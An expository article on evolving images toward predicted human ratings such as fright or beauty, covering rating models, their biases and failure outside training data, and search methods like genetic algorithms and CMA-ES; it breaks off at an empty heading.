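# Evolving images toward a predicted human rating, and where such optimisation goes wrong

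## What does it mean to evolve an image toward a human judgement?

Evolving an image toward a human judgement is a way of searching for pictures that people would rate highly on some quality, such as beauty, fearfulness or technical finish. A computer program makes a batch of images, obtains a score for each, and builds the next batch from altered copies of the best. Such a program is called an evolutionary algorithm, and the score is called the fitness. Artists and engineers have used the method since the 1980s, at first with a person doing the scoring. In more recent work, the score often comes from a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a new image.

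Suppose the task is to find the image that people would call most frightening. Nobody can write a formula for fright. A dark corridor and a brightly lit face can both be frightening, so a programmer has no obvious features to score. Yet almost anyone can rate how frightening a picture is on a scale of 1 to 10. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, notes that most engineering research optimises things whose performance can be defined numerically, whereas pictures and music can often be judged only by a person's impression. An evolutionary algorithm can work with impressions because it only needs a way to rank better candidates above worse ones.

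### The loop and the generator

The vocabulary comes from biology. Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, separates the genotype, which is the coded recipe for an individual, from the phenotype, which is what the recipe produces. Selection acts on the phenotype, because people judge the picture, while random variation changes the genotype. In Sims's simplest scheme, the genotype is a row of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number typically has a one-in-five chance of mutating, which means shifting by a random amount of up to 0.4 in either direction. Two parents can also mate, with the child taking each number from either parent with equal probability. Mutation and mating are both random, so the direction comes from choosing which pictures reproduce, and fitness rises over repeated rounds, or generations.

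If the genotype is the pixels themselves, a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Many systems therefore evolve a much shorter list, the latent vector z, which a trained network called the generator, G, turns into an image G(z). The generator often comes from a generative adversarial network, where it trains against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator adjusts until the discriminator can no longer do so reliably. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, trained a generator on 81,444 artworks and gave it latent vectors of 100 numbers. Altering a few of those numbers usually yields another painting-like picture, whereas altering a few thousand pixels at random would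 only add noise.

The human judgement, H, is the average rating that the intended people would give an image if asked. The aim is to find the z that maximises H(G(z)). H depends on who those people are. In one of Hall and Yaman's runs, five people rated every picture, and their ratings of one picture covered the whole scale from 1 to 10. The average rating of that picture describes nobody's opinion of it. Sims doubted that a search based on opinion has a single best answer, and expected many different peaks worth visiting.

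No program can compute H. Experimenters can estimate it by asking a sample of people, or they can use a proxy, meaning any measurable stand-in for the human judgement. The proxy that matters most here is a rating model, a network M trained on human ratings to predict the rating of a new image. (Researchers also call it a reward model, a preference model or a quality estimator.) Experimenters using a rating model search for the z that maximises M(G(z)), hoping that H(G(z)) is also large there.

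### Where the fitness comes from

The most direct way to measure fitness is to have a person judge each image. Takagi defines interactive evolutionary computation as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a human user in place of the fitness function. The user may score the images or only pick which ones should breed. People are inconsistent and their taste drifts as they work, but Takagi reports simulations, based on measured human fluctuations, in which the search was hardly affected. The target is also wide, since images that the user cannot tell apart are equally good.

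A bodily or brain signal can replace the spoken rating. For fright, an obvious candidate is the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, describes the general scheme. Physiologists specify the bodily state that goes with relaxation or excitement, sensors record the user's actual state, and the algorithm adjusts the stimulus to shrink the difference. Takagi and colleagues had begun trials on a vibrating chair with eight settings and on the emotions of people watching films, but had completed neither by 2008. *Hands-free Evolution of 3D-printable Objects via Eye Tracking* (2013) applied the idea to gaze, following an earlier attempt by Holmes and Zanker that evolved only the proportions of a rectangle. Such signals spare the user the effort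 of deciding, but someone must still view every image, and sweating or a long look can have causes other than the reaction the experimenter wants to measure.

Other researchers replaced the human judge with formulas for what makes a picture good. Norton, Heath and Ventura list several in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, including how closely an image's colours match those of highly rated photographs on Flickr, and how complex the image is, judged by how well it compresses. Neumann, Pyromallis and Alexander (2018), in *Evolution of Images with Diversity and Constraints Using a Generator Network*, used five hand-written measures as fitness for a search over z. Two are the average hue and saturation of the pixels. Smoothness, for an image of N pixels with three colour channels, is 1 − (sum of gradients)/3N, where a gradient is the size of the colour change between adjoining pixels.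 Symmetry combines how well the picture mirrors itself horizontally, vertically and diagonally. The global contrast factor adds up brightness differences between neighbouring pixels at nine resolutions, with most weight on the middle ones.

Neumann and colleagues used one generator for celebrity faces and one for butterflies. When the search minimised hue or saturation alone, the face generator produced abstract images, although they had at first assumed it would return something face-like for any input vector z. They then multiplied the feature score by a realness penalty from the discriminator, which was close to zero for the most realistic images, and minimised the product. The faces came back, but the penalty now dominated the product, and the search could only reach average hues between 0.084 and 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once they stopped the penalty from varying among images that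 were already realistic enough, the range widened to between 0.034 and 0.489, but the face with the highest hue looked less real. High symmetry produced egg-like shapes with little detail, which did well on the formula but looked less like faces.

Symmetry and contrast are very different from beauty or fright. The pilot study *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* had people steer evolution and also rate the products of automatic runs. It concluded that the field needs measures that better reflect what users prefer. *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (2020) cites psychological research according to which aesthetic experience depends partly on things outside the artefact. If that is right, no function of the pixels, including a rating model that receives only the picture, will capture all of that experience.

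A rating model's standard still comes from people, but they do their work before the search begins. They rate a large collection of images once, the network learns to predict the ratings, and the algorithm can then use M as often as it needs to. Hall and Yaman used a network called NIMA (Neural Image Assessment), which had learned from more than 250,000 images rated by hobby photographers. Because the network learned from ratings, nobody had to specify what makes a picture attractive, but for the same reason it is hard to tell what the network has learned to rate highly.

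### Why models replaced people

Because people tire, a human-scored run usually lasts at most 10 or 20 generations, according to Takagi's 2001 survey. Each generation is also small, because the pictures have to fit on a screen together. Sims showed users 20 to 40 at a time, while genetic algorithms with a computable fitness commonly used populations of 100 to 1000 or more. Twenty pictures over twenty generations makes 400 judgements. Neumann and colleagues scored images by formula and evolved them with an algorithm called CMA-ES. They allowed a run the equivalent of 80,000 iterations, and it finished in 80 minutes. A person spending three seconds on each of 80,000 pictures would need about 67 hours.

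Rating models have the same advantage. In Hall and Yaman's experiment, about half the pictures in each generation were mutated, and each mutation was a 100-step search, using NIMA's score to decide whether to keep the latest change. With 15 pictures per generation, the model produced roughly 750 scores between one questionnaire and the next, while the five human raters saw 15 pictures.

Researchers also tried to reduce the user's work, for instance by asking for a choice between two pictures instead of marks for a whole screen. In a 2008 review, Takagi considered a learned model of the user the most effective remedy, but explained why such a model is hard to get. The tired user supplies the training data, so there is never much of it. Users also mark pictures relative to the others on the screen, so a 3 in one generation is not equivalent to a 3 in the next. One way to correct for this is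 to carry a picture over to the next generation. If its mark falls from 3 to 2, the pictures around it have presumably improved by about a point, so the program adds a point to every mark in the new generation. Errors build up as this repeats, but predictions were still better than with uncorrected marks.

Another remedy was to borrow models trained on other users. A preliminary test suggested that this would help with designing microscopic mechanical devices and lighting a computer-generated scene, where people roughly agree, but not with logos, where choices depend on personal taste. Fright may be closer to lighting than to logos, but this would have to be tested, and the answer determines whether a single M can serve for everyone.

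### From biomorphs to latent vectors

Takagi traces the field to the zoologist Richard Dawkins, whose 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* described a program that drew small branching figures, called biomorphs, from a handful of genes. The user picked a figure, the program drew its mutated offspring, and insect-like shapes emerged after enough rounds. Sims extended the idea to full-colour pictures. Each genotype was a formula that computed a colour for each pixel from its coordinates, and a mutation could exchange one function for another or wrap the whole formula inside a new one, so formulas could grow. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations on a supercomputer, with a person choosing one or two parents each time. Sims kept the person because aesthetic success is difficult to measure automatically, but the paper's suggestions for future work include saving users' choices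 over many sessions and building a system that could generalise from them and generate images to match, which is a rating model in outline.

In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) tried five neural network designs to learn one user's preferences and then evolve pictures without the user. According to Norton and colleagues, the networks took in every pixel of the images the user had selected and had minimal success because there were too few examples for so many inputs. Later systems used fewer inputs. Norton and colleagues' own program, DARCI, reduces each image to 102 measured features and trains a separate network for each of 211 adjective meanings, with an average of about 33 positive examples each.

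Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, kept human selection but spread the fatigue over many people. Any visitor could take up a published picture and continue its evolution (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). Users published more than 7,500 images in three years. A session lasted about 20 generations on average, which is Takagi's limit, but the average image had 151 generations of ancestry. Of the 763 top-rated images, fewer than 2% had taken 20 generations or less, and Secretan and colleagues take this as a sign that branching reached pictures a lone user would have missed. They are probably right, but this is weak evidence that longer lineages make better pictures, because the rest of the top-rated images averaged 154 generations, hardly more than the site as a whole.

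Evolving images inside a generator came last. *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning* (2020) describes how Bontrager and colleagues evolved the latent vector of a trained generator. According to Hall and Yaman, Bontrager's group first used this method to search for artificial fingerprints that would match as many people as possible, and in 2018 they let users steer the same sort of search toward faces and shoes. Artbreeder, a website modelled on Picbreeder, brought generators to the public the same year.

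Hall and Yaman could therefore compare the two kinds of scoring directly. Starting from the same 15 random images, they ran 25 generations using five people's average rating as fitness, and another 25 using NIMA's score. Fitness rose in both runs. They then paired ten of the best images from each run with random output from the same generator and asked 31 new people, whose ratings had not been used to train the model or guide the search, which they liked better. These people chose the images evolved with human ratings 60% of the time and those evolved with NIMA's score 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. The test was small, and it was hard for NIMA, which had been trained mostly on photographs but had to score near-abstract art. The run with human raters also relied on NIMA to guide its mutations. Even so, M(G(z)) had climbed for much of the automatic run while the new ratings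 gave no sign that H(G(z)) had moved, which leaves open whether H(G(z)) rises when M(G(z)) does.

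## How is a model of human ratings built, and what does it miss?

Whether H(G(z)) rises with M(G(z)) depends first on how good M is. Researchers build rating models in much the same way, whatever quality they want to predict. They choose a set of images, collect ratings, average the ratings for each image, train a network to reproduce the averages, and test it on held-out images. Their choices at every step affect what the model's scores mean.

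### From ratings to a trained network

In *SpiderNets*, Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025) built a model of how frightening people find pictures of spiders. They intended it for exposure therapy, in which a patient with a phobia faces a graded series of frightening stimuli. Software could pick the next picture if it could predict the patient's fear. They used an existing collection of 313 pictures, 281 of which contained spiders. Earlier, 152 adults with a fear of spiders had each completed 95 trials with the collection, rating one picture in each trial from 0 (no fear) to 100 (extreme fear).

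Pegler and colleagues dropped four people whose ratings differed strongly from everyone else's. That left 13,532 ratings, and they averaged the roughly 43 for each picture. The averages ran from 1.82 to 83.15, mostly near the middle. Each average estimates the human judgement H, but only for adults who are afraid of spiders. People who keep tarantulas would presumably rate the same pictures very differently.

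Other projects show people two images and ask which is better. The network still gives each image a single score, and training adjusts the network so that the chosen image tends to score higher. In the usual version, the predicted probability that people choose image A over image B is 1/(1 + e^−(M(A) − M(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero or maximum.

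Three hundred pictures are far too few to train an image network from scratch. Researchers therefore start with a network already trained on a large general collection of images, which turns any picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. Pegler and colleagues tried four such networks. In each, they replaced the final layer, which sorted pictures into classes, with a small stack of new layers that output a single number, the predicted fear. They trained only the new layers at first, then the whole network. Training adjusts the network's internal weights in small steps to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and the average human ratings. During training, they also flipped, rotated, recoloured and blurred the pictures at random, so that the network would predict ratings for new pictures more accurately.

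### How researchers measure the error

A network with more than 20 million weights could memorise 313 pictures, so its error on the training pictures means little. Pegler and colleagues divided the pictures into five parts, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They also divided the raters into two groups of 74, trained the network on the first group's average ratings, and compared its predictions with the second group's averages. Each test therefore used only pictures and raters that had not been used in training.

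Several measures of error are common. For n held-out images, let yᵢ be the average human rating of image i and ŷᵢ the model's prediction.

- The mean absolute error is (1/n) Σ|ŷᵢ − yᵢ|, the size of a typical miss in points on the rating scale.
- The root mean square error is √((1/n) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²), which penalises large misses more heavily.
- R², the share of variance explained, is 1 − Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²/Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the mean of all the yᵢ. A perfect model reaches 1, and a model that predicts ȳ for every image gets 0.
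- A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how nearly the predictions and ratings lie on a straight line, and Spearman's ρ compares only their order.

A model that scores every image 20 points too high can still have a correlation of 1 with human ratings. This is often harmless for evolution, because a constant error doesn't change the order of the candidates.

The best single spider model had a mean absolute error of 9.78 points and an R² of 0.61. Its root mean square error was 12.5, compared with about 20 for predicting the overall mean for every picture. Averaging the predictions from ten rounds of training reduced the mean absolute error to 9.13 and raised R² to 0.66. No model could reach an R² of 1, because another group of raters would have produced slightly different averages. Pegler and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 0.97 from the agreement among 74 raters,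 so most of the remaining error comes from the model rather than from noise in the ratings. More pictures of the same kind would probably not have helped this network much, since its learning curve had almost flattened by 313 pictures.

Pegler and colleagues think a 10-point error is good enough for arranging pictures in a rough order under a therapist's supervision, and that seems fair. But the errors were largest for the least and the most frightening pictures, probably because the collection contained few of either. A search for the most frightening image therefore relies on predictions from a part of the scale where the model is least accurate.

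They also checked which parts of a picture drove the predictions, using Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that raise the predicted fear. A researcher outlined the spider in each of the 281 pictures that had one, and in all four networks the heatmap was on average stronger inside the outline than outside it. The networks therefore probably did not rely mainly on the backgrounds, but this does not show which features of a spider raise the score. Errors were still higher for spiders in human surroundings, and a golden spider worn as jewellery was among the difficult cases.

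Spiders are a narrow subject, and a network might learn only that a large, close spider scores high. In *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect*, Graham, Conwell and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of images. They used 180 networks trained only on ordinary vision tasks, such as recognising objects, without training them further. From each network's features, they fitted a linear formula to predict people's ratings of arousal (how stirred they felt), valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was) and beauty. One set had 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, with arousal and valence ratings from 822 people and beauty ratings from 751. Another had 512 images, including art.

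They estimated how much variance any model could explain by repeatedly splitting the raters in half and correlating the two halves' averages. The average network explained 53% of that variance, and the best explained 72%. On arousal and beauty, the average network predicted the group's ratings about as well as the most typical third of the raters did. Networks with random weights did much worse, and the later layers of a trained network did better than the early ones, so the prediction draws on more than colour or contrast. These results help to explain why a small output layer is enough, since the features already contain much of the information required. According to Pegler and colleagues, *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, put the best result at 87%, for networks trained on images together with text. In the 2024 survey, ratings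 of landscapes were among the easiest to predict and ratings of art among the hardest, which is a problem for anyone who wants to evolve art.

### The Nightmare Machine

The largest collection of votes on frightening images came from a website. Over nine months, more than 300,000 people from 147 countries cast 1,091,345 votes on 500 computer-generated faces, labelling each scary or not scary. Yanardag, Obradovich and colleagues describe the project in *Nightmare Machine* (2021).

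Yanardag and colleagues trained a generator on 202,599 photographs of celebrities and used it to produce random faces of 64 by 64 pixels. They then made the faces eerie using neural style transfer, which keeps the content of one picture while giving it the colours and textures of another. They used the same style picture for every face. The faces were not evolved, and the votes had no influence on how they were made, so the project provides evidence about rating models and fear, but not about what a search would find.

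The votes split almost evenly between scary and not scary. To test whether a network could learn the difference, Yanardag and colleagues took the 200 faces with the most scary votes and the 200 with the most not-scary votes. They divided each group into 100 faces for training, 30 for tuning and 70 for testing, and adapted a pretrained network to tell the two groups apart. It classified 65% of the test faces correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

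That is a poor result, and too few votes can't be the reason, since with about 2,200 votes per face, chance would shift the share of scary votes by only a percentage point or so. The task should also have been fairly easy, because the 100 faces in the middle were left out. A likelier explanation is that 200 training faces were too few for the model to learn such fine differences. All the faces came from one generator and one style picture, whereas the spider collection ranged from bare cobwebs to close-ups. A model that looks accurate because its test images vary widely can be of little use for ranking similar images. It has to rank similar images late in an evolutionary run, when most candidates descend from the same few parents.

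Yanardag and colleagues also tested whether the images frightened anyone. People may vote "scary" because a picture fits their idea of a scary picture, without feeling anything. The researchers randomly assigned 752 people, recruited online, to see one of three sets: the ten faces with the most scary votes, the ten with the fewest, or ten photographs of real people with neutral expressions. Everyone filled in two standard questionnaires, one on anxiety at that moment and one on positive and negative feelings.

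Both sets of generated faces, the scariest and the least scary, made people more anxious than the photographs did, by 0.58 and 0.48 standard deviations respectively. They also produced more negative feelings, by 0.66 and 0.59 standard deviations. The two generated sets did not differ significantly on either measure. The scariest faces scored slightly higher on both, so there may be a small real difference, but most of the effect must have come from something that nearly all the generated faces shared. The style transfer is the most likely cause, although the generated faces also differed from the photographs in being small, distorted and artificial. Over a million votes had ranked the faces by how scary people called them, but the two ends of that ranking produced nearly the same anxiety, so even a model that predicted the votes perfectly would have been a weak predictor of fear.

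### General AI models and single artists as raters

Collecting ratings is slow, and a general AI model that accepts images can rate them without any special training. Romeo and Testolin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They used 1,356 photographs that 204 people, mostly Europeans, had rated for valence, arousal and the wish to approach or avoid. Another 124 people had rated 510 of the photographs for six emotions, including fear. Romeo and Testolin asked each AI model to pretend to be a participant in a psychology experiment, repeated each question ten times, and averaged the answers. The photographs are available only on request, so the models had very probably not trained on them.

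GPT-4o came closest to the human averages, with Spearman correlations between 0.77 and 0.91 for the first three scales and between 0.79 and 0.90 for the emotions. These are high for a model not trained on the task. GPT-4o tended to overstate the strength of emotions, especially for pictures that moved people strongly. For an algorithm that only ranks candidates, this matters less than complete misjudgements, such as a photograph that GPT-4o rated 6 out of 7 for sadness when the human average was 1.4. Romeo and Testolin suspect that the models mostly analyse what a scene means, which can differ greatly from what people feel on seeing it.

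The repeated answers also varied much less than people's do, so ten answers from one model are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. GPT-4o was furthest from the human average on the pictures where people disagreed most, and for emotions this correlation was strong (r = 0.69). A developer who replaces a panel of raters with a general AI model therefore gets a fairly good estimate of the average but hardly any information about how much people disagree.

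At the opposite extreme, a model can be built from one person's ratings. The artist Andy Lomas grows intricate digital forms from 12 numbers. Over several weeks, he had scored 1,774 images of them from 0 to 10, with 0 for runs that failed to produce a form. *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning* reports that a pretrained network, modified to have a single output and trained on 1,421 of the images, predicted his scores for the other 353 with a root mean square error of 0.716. A network given only the 12 numbers had an error of 1.88. The paper proposes using such a model as the fitness function for an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, or to suggest new forms to the artist.

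An error of 0.7 points on a ten-point scale is impressive, but the task was in some ways easier than predicting fear. All the images came from one system, and 252 of them were empty frames, which must have been easy to score. The model predicts only what Lomas thought of that system's forms during those weeks, and the paper notes that an artist's judgement changes over time. Within those limits, it avoids a problem that every averaged model has, where other people's ratings move the scores away from the taste of the one person who will use them.

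### What the average hides

In the spider study, the model's predictions were off by 9.78 points for a picture's average rating and by 25.76 points for individual ratings. Yanardag and colleagues also had difficulty predicting individual votes from the person's other votes and those of similar voters. Counting a scary vote as +1 and a not-scary vote as −1, their method had a root mean square error of 0.93. Always predicting 0 would have given an error of 1.

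Some of the disagreement is geographic. Yanardag and colleagues grouped countries by their votes, which put the United States next to Canada, Japan next to Korea, and Portugal next to Spain. Voters in Greece and Switzerland found one of the ten scariest faces especially frightening, while voters in China and Taiwan mostly did not find it scary at all. The United States supplied the most votes, so the overall ranking leans toward American reactions.

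With aesthetic quality, the choice of raters can matter even more. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small network attached to CLIP, a pretrained network that relates images to text. Developers used it to select training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and researchers often use it to grade generated images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of its training scores in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. About 60% of its 428,632 training images were photographs from AVA, a dataset scored on an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The rest were images containing logos, rated by 18 volunteers. For most pictures outside AVA, the average score was one person's rating.

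The pooled scores measured different things, since contest voters had judged how good a photograph was for its theme, while the volunteers had judged pictures without a theme. Photographs entered under themes such as fear tended to get lower marks, so a model trained on the pooled scores may learn to mark down frightening subjects. AVA also records how much voters disagreed, and its creators found that the most divisive photographs were often unconventional. Training the predictor on average scores discarded the information about disagreement.

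Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for high quality. They were mostly oil paintings, Japanese woodblock prints, watercolours and photographs, and none came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. On 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, the predictor gave a score of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of realistic street scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached the threshold.

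Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a western taste that the predictor learned from its raters. The WikiArt results are good evidence of a taste for realism. The museum results are harder to interpret, because many of the low-scoring collections consist largely of photographed objects, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor favours flat pictures. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, and only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. A bias against photographs of objects would explain much of that without any cultural bias. Both biases may well be present, and separating them would require comparing similar kinds of picture from different cultures.

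### Images that are meant to be ugly

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training image generators toward one general taste narrows what people can make with them. Their best-known example is Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. HPSv3, a 2025 preference model that scores an image together with its text description, gave the painting 5.23, while typical polished AI images score between about 10 and 15. Roughly 10,000 other paintings averaged 5.86, lower than the scores for most recent image generators.

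HPSv3's low score for *The Scream* could be a correct prediction of an average taste that differs from the judgement of art historians. The model predicts which of two images people would prefer, and many people might choose a glossy generated landscape over *The Scream* for their wall, though nobody asked them. Guo and colleagues object to the models' goal, but they don't consider such scores a technical failure, since the models do what their developers built them to do.

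In more telling experiments, Guo and colleagues rewrote 300 ordinary image descriptions to ask explicitly for features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or blurred detail. Image generators produced one picture from each original description and one from its rewritten version. The researchers then gave several preference models both pictures with the rewritten description and checked which picture scored higher. An AI judge, which agreed well with human raters, had decided which picture fitted that description better. HPSv3 gave the better-fitting picture the higher score only 38% of the time. BLIP, a network trained to match images with text and never adjusted to human preferences, did so 96.5% of the time, so the requests were not too hard to interpret. But the preference models varied widely. PickScore, an older one, reached 85%, which suggests that the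 bias depends on how developers collect and filter the preferences.

The test with emotions matters most for evolving frightening pictures. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look sad, angry or fearful while trying to keep everything else the same. When the description was of a fearful face, HPSv3 gave the fearful version the higher score only 32% of the time, compared with 79% for BLIP. For angry faces, the figures were 19% for HPSv3 and 96% for BLIP. A search that used HPSv3 as its fitness would tend to make a face look happier even when the user had asked for a frightened one.

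How HPSv3's developers chose their data may be part of the explanation. Almost 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40. Raters also had to pass a test that required 80% agreement with professional artists, and the developers kept only pairs of images for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering removes careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which people's tastes differ, and Guo and colleagues are right that unusual preferences would show up there.

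There are still good reasons to use a common standard. If a designer knows nothing about the person who will see an image, the average rating is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Averaging also reduces the noise that mood and attention add to single ratings. Graham and colleagues showed that the shared part of taste is large enough for networks to predict much of it, and an evolutionary algorithm with one fitness score needs a single number for each image. Guo and colleagues consider the objections that most of the features they defend are simply technical flaws and that pleasing the majority is a sensible default. They answer that even blur can be deliberate, and that pleasing the majority should not come at the expense of people with other tastes. They also argue, without measuring the effect, that a system that keeps "correcting" unusual requests will push its users toward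 the majority's taste.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Guo and colleagues accept a general preference as the default so long as an explicit request can override it. Developers face a harder problem earlier, when they decide whose ratings to collect and what to ask the raters. A search for frightening images needs ratings of fear from people who resemble the intended audience. A model of what most people like is unsuitable for that search, however accurately it predicts their liking.

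### Accuracy on images like the training images

Even with better-chosen raters and questions, testing the model on held-out images would have a limitation. These images come from the same collection as the training images, so a low error on them shows only that the model works on similar images. A search generates new images, and the ones it keeps may look unlike any that people have rated.

To see what their networks had learned, Pegler and colleagues used a trained spider model to adjust a synthetic image step by step, raising its predicted fear as far as possible. They optimised the image directly, without evolution. For the model built on ResNet, one of their four pretrained networks, 500 such images had an average predicted fear of 157 on a scale that ends at 100. The most frightening real picture in the collection had an average rating of 83. The synthetic images did contain spider-like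 shapes, and an ordinary image classifier labelled 84% of them as tarantulas. But people could not have given a rating of 157, and Pegler and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the images.

With the same settings, the model built on another network, ConvNeXtV2, produced shimmering patterns with no recognisable object, and the classifier detected a spider in only 13% of them. Their average predicted fear was 101, higher than any rating a person could give. On held-out photographs, this model had been slightly more accurate than the first, with a mean absolute error of 10.05 against 10.68.

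## How does the search find images with higher scores?

Pegler and colleagues raised the predicted fear of their synthetic spiders by calculating, from the network's internal weights, which changes to the image would increase it. An evolutionary algorithm does without that calculation. It tries out latent vectors and compares the scores M(G(z)) of the resulting images. A made-up score for a latent vector of only two numbers is enough to follow the steps:

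R(z) = −(z₁ − 2)² − (z₂ − 1)²

The score reaches its maximum of 0 at z = (2, 1) and falls with the squared distance from that point. The algorithm has no access to the formula, so it can only submit a pair of numbers and get back a score.

### Three evolutionary algorithms

The simplest algorithm keeps a single latent vector. It makes a copy, adds a small random amount to each number, and scores the result. If the mutated copy scores higher, it replaces the original. Otherwise the program discards it and tries again. Suppose the search starts at (0, 0), which scores −5. The first mutant, (0.6, 0.3), scores −2.45, so it replaces the original. The next, (0.9, −0.4), scores −3.17, so the program discards it, even though its first number was closer to the target. The score can never fall, but the search can get stuck at an image that no small change improves. In a common variant, zero-order search,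 the program makes a batch of mutants and moves to the best one.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population, and each generation has four steps:

1. Score every latent vector in the population.
2. Select parents, for instance by drawing a few vectors at random and taking the one with the highest score (a tournament).
3. Cross pairs of parents, so that each number in a child comes from one parent or the other.
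4. Mutate the children by adding a little random noise.

Crossover can combine the strengths of two parents. In the example, the parents (1.5, −0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) score −2.81 and −3.25. A child that takes its first number from the first parent and its second from the other, (1.5, 0.9), scores −0.26. The child with the opposite combination, (0.2, −0.6), scores −5.80 and will probably leave no offspring. Crossover works well here because each number contributes separately to the score, which is rarely true in an image generator.

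CMA-ES, the algorithm that Neumann and colleagues used on faces and butterflies, keeps a description of a bell-shaped cloud instead of a population. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, derives it step by step. In each generation, the program samples λ latent vectors:

zₖ = m + σ · N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size (the step size), and N(0, C) is a random vector from a bell-shaped distribution whose shape depends on the covariance matrix C. The program ranks the samples by score and updates m, σ and C.

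- The new mean is m′ = Σ wᵢzᵢ, a weighted average of the best μ samples, usually about half of them. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and better samples get larger weights.
- The new covariance matrix is, in its basic form, C′ = (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁ppᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ. Each yᵢ = (zᵢ − m)/σ is a step that led to a good sample, and p is a running sum of the mean's recent moves in which older moves fade. Adding yyᵀ stretches the cloud along the direction of y, so similar steps become more likely. The small constants c₁ and c_μ set how fast the shape changes.
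- The new step size is σ′ = σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖q‖/E − 1)], where c_σ and d_σ are constants. The vector q is another running sum of recent moves, corrected for the shape of the cloud, and E is the length it would have on average if selection were random, about √n for n numbers. When recent moves point the same way, q is long and σ grows. When they cancel out, σ shrinks.

Suppose the cloud starts at (0, 0) with σ = 1 and equal spread in both directions. The four samples are the two earlier mutants plus (−0.5, 0.2) and (−0.3, −0.8), which score −6.89 and −8.53. The earlier mutants score best, and weighting them 2/3 and 1/3 moves the mean to about (0.7, 0.07), which scores −2.56. The mutant (0.9, −0.4), which the first algorithm discarded, now helps to move the mean. The two successful steps are larger in the first number than in the second (0.51 against 0.11 in the covariance update), so the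 cloud stretches in the first direction, where more of the remaining distance lies.

For a latent vector of n numbers, C has n² entries. That is a manageable 10,000 when n is 100, but 268 million when n is 16,384. At that size, by Hansen's rule of thumb, the part of the update based on the current samples would also take tens of millions of generations to learn the shape. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) therefore used a diagonal version, which learns one width for each number and ignores how the numbers vary together.

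### Pixels, latents and starting noise

The same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on whether it changes an image's pixels or a generator's latent vector. Mutating raw pixels mostly adds static, whereas a small change to the latent vector usually gives another plausible picture. The generator also limits the result, since one trained only on animals will keep the search among images of animals.

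Most recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds more and more random noise to real images, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often 50 times, usually guided by a text description called a prompt. If the program adds no further randomness, the starting noise and the prompt determine the image. The starting noise can then serve as z. It has 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 65,536 in the larger SDXL, far more than a typical latent vector in the older generators.

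Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Evolution Search* that the coarse part of the starting noise affects the picture more than the fine detail. When they added disturbances of equal strength to the noise, coarse ones, which vary slowly across the picture, changed its layout, while fine ones hardly changed anything visible. Their search therefore keeps the fine detail fixed and evolves only the coarse part, which at their usual setting has 1/256 as many numbers. The algorithm is a simpler relative of CMA-ES that adjusts the centre and widths of its cloud to match the five best candidates so far.

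With a budget of 200 images from SDXL and the LAION aesthetic predictor as fitness, this search reached an average score of 6.49. The same algorithm reached only 5.96 when it searched all of the noise, because 200 scores contain too little information to adjust tens of thousands of numbers. It reached 5.84 when it searched only the fine detail, and 5.66 in a randomly chosen space as small as the coarse one. Random sampling within the coarse space reached 6.28. Searching the coarse space instead of all the noise therefore added 0.53 points, while using evolution instead of random sampling added 0.21. In Ye and colleagues' main comparison, drawing 200 images from ordinary noise and keeping the best gave 6.35, so evolution in the full space may have done worse than random sampling there.

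### The Gaussian shell

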